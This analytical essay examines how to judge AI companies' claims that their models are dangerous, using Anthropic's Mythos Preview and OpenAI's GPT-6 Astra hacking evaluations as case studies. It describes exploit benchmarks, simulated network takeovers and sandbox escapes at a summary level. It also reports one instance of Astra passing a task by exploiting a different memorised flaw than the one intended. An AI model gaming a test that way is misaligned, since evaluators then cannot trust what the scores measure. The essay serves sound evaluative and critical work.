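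The cost of withholding a model depends on how much computing power the company has to spare. Suppose a company can serve 100 units of work a day, and customers of its existing model already use all of them at a price of 1 per unit. Releasing a better model to everyone at 1.2 per unit would raise daily revenue from 100 to 120, however many people wanted it, so withholding it entirely costs 20 a day. But if the company sells 20 units of the new model to selected customers at 2 each, and the other 80 units still go to customers of the existing model at 1 each, it also earns 120, so the restriction costs nothing.

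If the same company had enough computers for 400 units, and demand was for 100 units of the old model and 400 of the new one, general release would bring in 480 instead of 100. The company would therefore give up 380 by withholding the new model.

An outsider can look for signs of which case applies, such as usage limits, waiting lists or price rises on the company's existing models around the time of the announcement. Rivals matter too, because a company that withholds a model when a competitor is about to release a similar one risks losing customers for good. A company with a long lead has less to lose by waiting.

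Restricted access also does badly on Spence's condition. A company with an exceptional model loses more sales by withholding it than a company with an ordinary one, so on revenue alone bluffing costs less than telling the truth. However, only the honest company avoids the damage that a dangerous model might cause after release, and the lawsuits that might follow. The signal separates the two companies only if that benefit outweighs the extra lost sales.

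Restricting access to a model also makes it less risky for a company to overstate what the model can do, because fewer people can try it and find it disappointing. The company can remove much of that advantage by giving access to testers who are free to publish unfavourable results.

### Reading silence

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for why a seller with private information might end up revealing it. For example, a used-car dealer might have a certificate for each car with an inspection grade from 1 to 10, which the dealer can hide but can't forge. A dealer with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is 9 at best, so a dealer with a 9 gains by showing it too, and so on down the scale. In the end, dealers hide the certificates of only the worst cars, and buyers assume that a hidden grade is a low one.

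It would be convenient if AI companies' silence worked like this, because nobody would then have to force them to publish. But the argument needs conditions that don't hold well here:

- Everyone has to agree on which news is bad. Buyers agree that a grade of 2 is worse than a 9. A high score on a hacking test is good news to many customers and alarming to a regulator, so silence about it could mean that the model is too weak to boast about or too strong to admit to.
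- Buyers have to know that the seller has the information. A company may not have run the test, or may have run it with poor elicitation and got a reassuring score. It can even avoid a test because it doesn't want to know the answer.
- The certificate has to be hard to fake. A company's summary of its own tests is closer to the dealer's word than to an inspection certificate.
- Showing it has to be cheap. Details of how a model attacked real software could help criminals, which gives an honest company a good reason for silence and a dishonest one a good excuse.

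Outsiders can't infer anything from a company's silence about a model if they don't know the model exists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance.

A company's silence about a danger is more informative when the company has promised to report on it. If its framework commits it to test for three dangers and its system card covers only two, the company should explain the omission. But readers can learn little from the lack of a hacking designation from Anthropic, because its policy has no hacking tier.

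### The dispute over motives

Much of the public argument is about why AI companies warn about their products at all. It covers predictions of human extinction as well as capability tiers, and critics make at least three different accusations.

The most common way a company gains from a claim is through hype. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by Richard Seymour, applies the term to the AI industry. Two Anthropic researchers prompted the essay. Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the risk above 10% within a decade. Seymour argues that such warnings present the insiders' work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. In his account, the risk even becomes a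 reason to build the technology, because if responsible people don't, irresponsible people will.

Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks executives who spoke of existential risk in 2023 now talk more about AI taking jobs. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning about AI systems that could design and train their successors. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that critics saw these warnings as fear-mongering, or as a calculated attempt to win over investors before the companies went public.

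Another accusation is that AI companies use talk of danger as a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Tobacco companies created doubt about a present harm, while in his view AI companies flood the discussion with possible future harms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argues that talk of danger helps hold off regulators.

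A company may also gain through regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe the legislation on frontier labs that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026. On this view, a company exaggerates the danger to get rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

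The last two accusations depend on opposite government responses, since distraction works if governments leave the companies alone and capture works if they act. A company could want strict rules on one subject and none on another, but a critic who makes both accusations should name the rules. A proposal that would bind the company making it could still be an attempt at capture. Amodei suggested in June that regulators should be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, but such a rule could still help Anthropic if it hurt competitors more.

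Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all of these stories are clearly false, for three reasons. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned the public for years, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. Alexander also points to employees who left. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

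Kokotajlo's refusal is much closer to Spence's costly signal than anything in a press release, because someone who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have had little reason to risk the money. The survey also helps, though researchers may also enjoy believing that their field decides the fate of humanity. Alexander somewhat loosely counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he quit to give his warnings.

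Alexander's second argument is that the company leaders had the same fears before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety. This is good evidence against the idea that he invented the fear to sell Claude.

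It is weaker evidence against the subtler critics. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". A sincere belief can still be commercially useful. If investors prefer founders who believe they are building the most important technology in history, those founders will run the biggest companies without anyone having to lie.

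The third argument is that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". That depends largely on whether frightening people is good for business.

### Do warnings sell?

Anthropic's IPO came closest to a public test. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion with that warning in its prospectus, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

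So the warning didn't drive investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, so the sentence in the prospectus wasn't a marketing decision, and Anthropic's executives had been giving similar warnings for years. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Share prices also don't show how investors reacted to the main tier announcements of 2026, because Anthropic was still private when it announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI was private when it declared Astra Critical in September.

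Reports from before the IPO suggest that at least some investors found the warnings a nuisance. *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that some wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it would make money. He responded coolly to suggestions that he maximise profits. A shorter item on the same site, *报道：Anthropic的IPO招股书将把AI反弹情绪列为风险因素*, relays CNBC's account of Anthropic's early meetings with bankers and investors. They repeatedly asked its finance chief ordinary business questions about competition, pressure on profit margins from open models, and what would happen if data centre construction slowed. Anthropic was also preparing to list public hostility to AI as a risk to the company, which suggests that fear isn't simply good for sales.

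OpenAI's position makes it harder to support the theory that AI companies issue warnings to attract investors. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as both companies' leaders called for slower development, Sam Altman said that going public would be "ill-advised", while Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion. If both companies were warning mainly to sell shares, it would be odd for OpenAI to put off its sale at that point. But private companies need investors too, so Altman's remark only counts against the narrower theory that the warnings are meant to promote a public offering.

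Evidence about customers is thinner and mixed. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some of the startups that buy from them. Whatever those startups thought about extinction, they had reason to worry about their access to better models. This suggests a warning may attract customers when the product is still on its way but put them off when the company also delays the product.

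If so, the example above should not have given both tiers the same gain of 100. A declaration that requires a pause might gain the company nothing with customers. The company would then lose 400 instead of 300 by declaring Tier B honestly, and it would do better by hiding as long as the chance of exposure was below 40%, instead of 30%.

The companies' paid advertising also suggests what they think appeals to consumers. Serazio, who describes AI as deeply unpopular, has studied more than seventy recent AI commercials, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. AI advertisements offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If danger appealed to ordinary consumers, it should appear in some of the commercials. It might still appeal to security departments, governments and investors, who are the likelier audience for a capability tier. A proper test would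 give these buyers the same description of a model with and without the tier label and compare what they would pay.

### Why a motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true

A bank that sells fire insurance gains from telling a homeowner that the wiring is dangerous. The homeowner should still have an electrician check it, because the bank's profit doesn't affect whether the wiring is dangerous. Likewise, whether a model can break into a hardened server doesn't depend on what its maker earns from the news. Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replied that the risks can be both real and profitable to talk about.

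The strongest philosophical objection in Seymour's essay also has little bearing on most tiers. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own, so stories in which it schemes against humanity mistake a description of its behaviour for a cause. Whether or not he is right, a working exploit is dangerous because the person using it can supply the goal.

Motives are also hard to assign to a whole company. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of an early OpenAI presentation where Page Hedley, an ethics adviser Amodei had hired, suggested a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. One company can hold both attitudes, and the people who run a test may not share the aims of the people who announce the result.

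A company's motive affects how much its claim should change a reader's mind, because the motive affects how likely the company is to make the claim when it is false. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has or hasn't reached a Tier A threshold, and that the company would announce a real crossing 90% of the time. If it would also announce a false one 60% of the time, its announcement should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to only 60%. If it would announce a false one 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%. An announcement should lower the estimate only if the company is more likely to announce a false crossing than a real one.

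At Tier B, denials are the weaker evidence. Suppose a company would deny a real crossing 70% of the time and would always deny one that hadn't happened. A reader who thought a crossing was 50% likely should lower that only to about 41% after a denial. An admission would be close to conclusive, because in this example the company never admits to a crossing that didn't happen. The percentages are made up, but the same reasoning applies without numbers. A reader should give little weight to a claim that suits the company and look instead for test results that outsiders have checked. The company deserves more trust when its claim does it serious harm, provided the reader has checked that the harm is real.

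## Checking a claim of danger against outside tests: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, largely because of how well it could hack. Outsiders examined the model closely over the following months, so it is a good case for practising how to separate what a company claimed from what it showed at the time and what other people found.

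Anthropic claimed in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work. It began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The $100 million probably overstates what the credits cost Anthropic, because they paid for use of its own model at prices it had set. The credits also worked partly like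 a free trial, since partners would pay those prices once the credits ran out.

The announcement bundled several claims together, with different evidence for each:

| What Anthropic claimed | What it showed on 7 April |
|---|---|
| Mythos had found thousands of serious unknown flaws | Details of a few flaws that developers had already patched, and a hand check of 198 reports |
| It could turn flaws into working attacks, mostly without human help | Descriptions of several attacks, and 181 working exploits in a Firefox test where the previous model had managed two |
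| This was a leap in hacking skill | Hacking tests that compared it with Anthropic's own earlier models |
| A general release would be too dangerous | The company's judgment |

Most of this evidence came from a technical post by Anthropic's staff, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. Instead, they published hashes of some of their write-ups. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document that produces the same string. When Anthropic later publishes its write-up of a flaw, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the company already had that write-up in April. This made bluffing riskier, but a hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

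### A restriction that no threshold required

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos that its decision to hold back the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so the restriction doesn't show that the model had reached a tier. The policy had no tier for hacking. The version that dropped any mention of cyber operations took effect on the day Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos, though that may be a coincidence.

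Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" for the dangers that its policy does cover. It found it hard to say whether Mythos had reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the usual protections. It judged that the model had not reached the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

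On the same day, it warned in the Glasswing announcement that such hacking skills could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. The two statements are compatible because the policy reserves "catastrophic" for extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and a wave of expensive cyberattacks could fall well short of that.

A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two readings of the footnote. In the first, the policy failed to hold back a dangerous model. In the second, Anthropic limited the release because of one specific threat, while the policy is about AI that becomes too powerful in general. The second is closer to Anthropic's account, and the company deserves some credit for doing more than its policy required. But no safety trigger was involved, since Anthropic could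 have released Mythos in April under its policy and could lift the restriction whenever it chose. Nobody could therefore check the decision to restrict the model, or a decision to lift the restriction, against a published threshold.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

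These tasks test separate skills, but a real attack needs many steps in a row, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure doesn't show much about its skill with industrial systems.

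In these tests, the institute gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In other outside testing that Anthropic summarised in the system card, Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software.

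The tests may also have underestimated the model. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute received after those tests, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, which tied with the earlier version of Mythos Preview and trailed the newer one. How the two models compare therefore depends on which version was tested. With only ten attempts each, luck could also explain much of the gap.

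This is good evidence, from a body that doesn't sell AI models, that Mythos could carry out long attacks by itself. It is weaker evidence for the headline claim about thousands of unknown flaws in well-tested software, because an attacker can take over a badly run network using known weaknesses.

### Exploits: about seven months ahead of trend

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A program may contain a mistake that lets an attacker corrupt its memory, but the attacker still has to work out which input will crash the program or make it run their code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses the two skills separately in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

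For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos reached its score about seven months before the trend line would have. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the jump could have been modest or very large. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

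Epoch AI compiled results that others had published. It attributes much of the jump to the UK institute's simulated networks and to three benchmarks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on all three benchmarks. University researchers led the first two, and Anthropic helped develop the third.

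ExploitBench is the most convincing of the three. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and a program scores the exploits automatically. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the test and checked the results and transcripts that Anthropic sent them. Mythos ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same setup, though one did so twice with its own proprietary tools. Small differences in how the testers ran the models are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

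The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the tested system had its sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, often cheaply.

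He was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test. Anthropic had removed the barrier that normally stops a hacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits did not use 181 different weaknesses. But ExploitBench left V8's own sandbox on, and Mythos escaped it in over half the cases. Full success in ExploitBench is like taking over one browser tab, which is serious but less so than taking over the computer.

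The objection that Mythos was only an incremental advance is harder to settle, because its seven-month lead over the trend can support either side. The trend was so steep that seven months was a lot of progress, which is why Epoch AI calls the jump large. But a seven-month lead also means that, on the earlier trend, other models would have caught up by about November. Cheng and colleagues themselves expected in May that models of this strength would be widely available in six to twelve months. Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws has held up better than its other claims, but the lead it described would not last long.

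### Why a count of flaws doesn't show a leap in finding them

Epoch AI found no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, because the strongest models already scored near the top of the existing ones. So it counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the launch of Mythos, but also with much new spending, including Glasswing's credits and a similar OpenAI programme.

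Suppose an old model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of use, and a new model finds them at the same rate. A company that spends $10,000 on the old model and then $100,000 on the new one will find 10 flaws, then 100. A graph of the results will show a tenfold jump when the company switches models, but the whole increase will have come from the extra spending.

A fair comparison would give both models the same budget on the same code. The closest comparison Epoch AI found is one of Anthropic's private tests, which measures finding and exploiting flaws together. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one Anthropic compared it with in April. That gap is much smaller than the one on ExploitBench.

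Results from real software projects conflict. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Curl may have had few flaws left to find, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

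The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This supports Marcus's point about open models, though he acknowledged that the models had worked on a simplified version of the problem. A model that is shown the right piece of code doesn't have to search a whole program for it. Many people had access to other models before April, but none of them had reported the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic found that flaw in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000, so perhaps nobody else had paid for such a search.

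Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already good at it and nobody has shown how much better Mythos is on a fixed budget. This seems fairer than the view of the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. His claim is firmer than the evidence allows.

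### False alarms and inflated severity

A tool that reports a thousand flaws is far less useful if 950 of them are false, because an expert has to check every one. The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who noted that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model made it harder for experts to check the claims. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared the announcement to a highlight reel from a film that nobody else had been allowed to see.

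Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. Outside contractors in those reviews agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The way the reports were selected is a bigger problem than their number. If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random, the 89% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But a second copy of Mythos had already filtered out reports that looked wrong or trivial, and Anthropic then sent the most severe ones to the reviewers. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often the model raises a false alarm before that filtering.

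Anthropic published better figures on 22 May. By then reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reports that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% described real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Partners also reported few false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs using Mythos, and its team considered the false-positive rate lower than that of human testers. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can check whether a flaw is real by trying to build an exploit. Epoch also cautions that these partners received free credits and aren't fully neutral.

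These figures largely resolve Khlaaf's complaint about false positives, at least for reports that Anthropic has filtered. Her other complaint remains unresolved, because curl's experience is only one informal comparison with other tools.

Software maintainers rated the model's findings as less severe than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of findings about five months after the launch. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the public list. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the list showed 202.

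By 2 November, the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. These totals include findings by other Claude models, not only Mythos. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the share confirmed, though a slow one. Patches may be few even if the flaws are real, because volunteers maintain much of this software and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

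The claim that the model could find thousands of real flaws has therefore held up, but Mythos overrated how serious they were. Roughly four in ten of the flaws it rated high or critical lost that rating when reviewers checked them. As of May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical, and at the reviewers' rate nearly 3,900 of those would keep the rating. The claim about every major operating system is harder to check, because the public list covers only open-source software and so can't be used to confirm flaws in Windows.

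### The general release, and what remains of the danger

In the 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos publicly. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released a model of the same class to everyone. Nolan (2026) reported the launch in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* and reminded readers that Anthropic had initially deemed the model too dangerous to release.

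However, the public did not get the restricted abilities. Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's arrangements with three levels of access for security professionals, so it was still restricting the strongest hacking functions six months after the original announcement.

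The launch came only 18 days after Anthropic said that no safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic explained that it had been improving the safeguards for months, that they were now "robust enough for a general release", and that it had made them strict enough to block some harmless requests. This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic's policy set no standard for "robust enough", so outsiders had to take the company's word in June, as they had in April.

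The June release therefore doesn't settle whether the danger was real or hype, because nobody has seen what would happen if everyone had the unrestricted model. Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5, which performs about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, came out without causing a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, host of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, finds this unpersuasive. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he suggests that safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, or most break-ins may still be undetected.

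Wiblin put the odds at 50/50 that people had overstated Mythos's hacking skills, and he withdrew his April description of it as an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic's announcement had made a weaker claim, that it had found flaws in every major operating system. An attacker may need to combine several flaws to get in, and iPhones are especially hard to break into. Anyone checking a claim of danger should start with the company's own wording, because critics may be refuting a stronger claim that someone else made.

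He also argued that society's response should depend on what AI can do, not on how far Mythos is ahead of other models. Evidence that cheap open models can find the same flaws can weaken Anthropic's claim to have the best model and strengthen its warning about the danger, so a reader should decide which claim is in question before counting that evidence for or against the company.

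## Checking a top-tier designation: GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI applied a published threshold when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A reader can therefore check each clause of the definition of Critical against the evidence, then work out what the company gave up by making the designation.

### Four weeks from suspicion to launch

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It announced this the next day and promised to test the model with government agencies and AI safety organisations. It told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The designation was precautionary, since OpenAI tightened its safeguards while still testing.

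On 18 August, in its post on pacing development, OpenAI cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the same day that the company had determined that Astra was a Critical risk. OpenAI did not make the firm designation until 1 September, when it wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, so anyone relying on Fortune's story would have dated the designation two weeks too early.

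The launch followed on 3 September, and Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". Axios reported that he was giving a personal view and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. In the system card it published that day, OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement, which fits poorly with Brockman's view.

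### What the perfect score measures

The most quoted number is Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw. A model earns partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit if any of the five attempts ends with it running code of its choice. The score means that Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw, but not necessarily on every attempt. It scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

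In the system card, OpenAI gives an example to explain its worry that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use. It then recalled a different, publicly documented flaw and succeeded with that one. Recalling and exploiting a known flaw also takes skill, but the task was meant to test a different skill.

OpenAI's replacement test uses 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on these, down from 100% on ExploitBench. The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from Astra having memorised the older answers, because the newer flaws may also be harder and the two scores were probably calculated differently. Since 31.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, the newer score must be an average over repeated attempts. A model that exploited every flaw in exactly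 one of five attempts would score 100% by ExploitBench's method and 20% by such an average.

The newer set is more useful for comparing models. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and rated High, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench but at most 5.5% on the newer flaws. Astra scored modestly higher than Sol on ExploitBench and nearly six times as high on the newer flaws.

While working on the newer set, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. This is better evidence for the designation than either score, because the threshold concerns zero-days and both tests start from known flaws. Astra also can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI was still disclosing the two flaws to the software's maintainers when it announced them, so outsiders could not yet check the claim.

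### Tests on real software

OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and on an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, other AI agents that work on parts of the task.

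After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

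OpenAI described the browser result on 1 September without mentioning the weaker copy, then disclosed it in the system card two days later. The omission made little difference because Astra later defeated the official release. If Astra had stopped after 29 hours, the 1 September description of a "hardened browser" would have been misleading.

Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

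That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own result. Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened", or its runs may have been shorter than the 41 hours Astra spent on the browser. OpenAI's card doesn't include Irregular's definition or time limits, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

### Matching the evidence to the threshold

The Critical tier has two alternative conditions, one on zero-day exploits and one on whole attacks. The table divides the wording of each condition into parts and lists the evidence available at launch beside each part.

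| Wording | Evidence at launch | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, two new V8 flaws, and Irregular's finds | Well |
| "of all severity levels" | Several severe flaws, but no breakdown by severity | Probably well enough |
| "many" critical systems | One browser and one operating system in OpenAI's expert tests; phones and databases in Irregular's | Unclear, because OpenAI sets no number |
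| "hardened real-world" systems | Success against an official browser release and a hardened kernel, but not against Irregular's fully hardened targets | Mixed |
| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas, but did ask for the second browser attack | Mostly |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets | Irregular's long attack scenarios, of which Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once | Partly |

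Whether Astra meets the condition on exploits depends mainly on what "many" means. If it means dozens of separately tested products, OpenAI didn't show that Astra meets it. But browsers and operating-system kernels are among the best-defended software in wide use, so a model that can break into one of each can probably break into much other software. Irregular's results strengthen that inference. The designation seems reasonable, though OpenAI reached it partly by extrapolating from a few targets.

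OpenAI could publish how many products its experts tried, including those that Astra failed to break into, without revealing anything dangerous. At present, nobody outside the company can tell whether the browser and the operating system were the only targets or the two best results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published better evidence about whole attacks three months later. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders analysed likely threats, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in. To take over the network, a model has to find a route that the builders missed, which is much closer to a novel attack on a hardened target than AISI's earlier tests of Mythos were. Both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's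 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the successor did so in all 12 of its runs.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This was the right way to check the threshold, which concerns what the model can do without safeguards. The network was simulated, but a government body ran the test, and the result supports OpenAI's designation.

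### Which outsiders tested what

OpenAI names several outside organisations in the system card, but only Irregular's results there concern hacking capability, so being named in the card doesn't mean that an organisation confirmed the designation.

| Outside tester | What it tested | When results came out |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking capability | At launch, in the system card |
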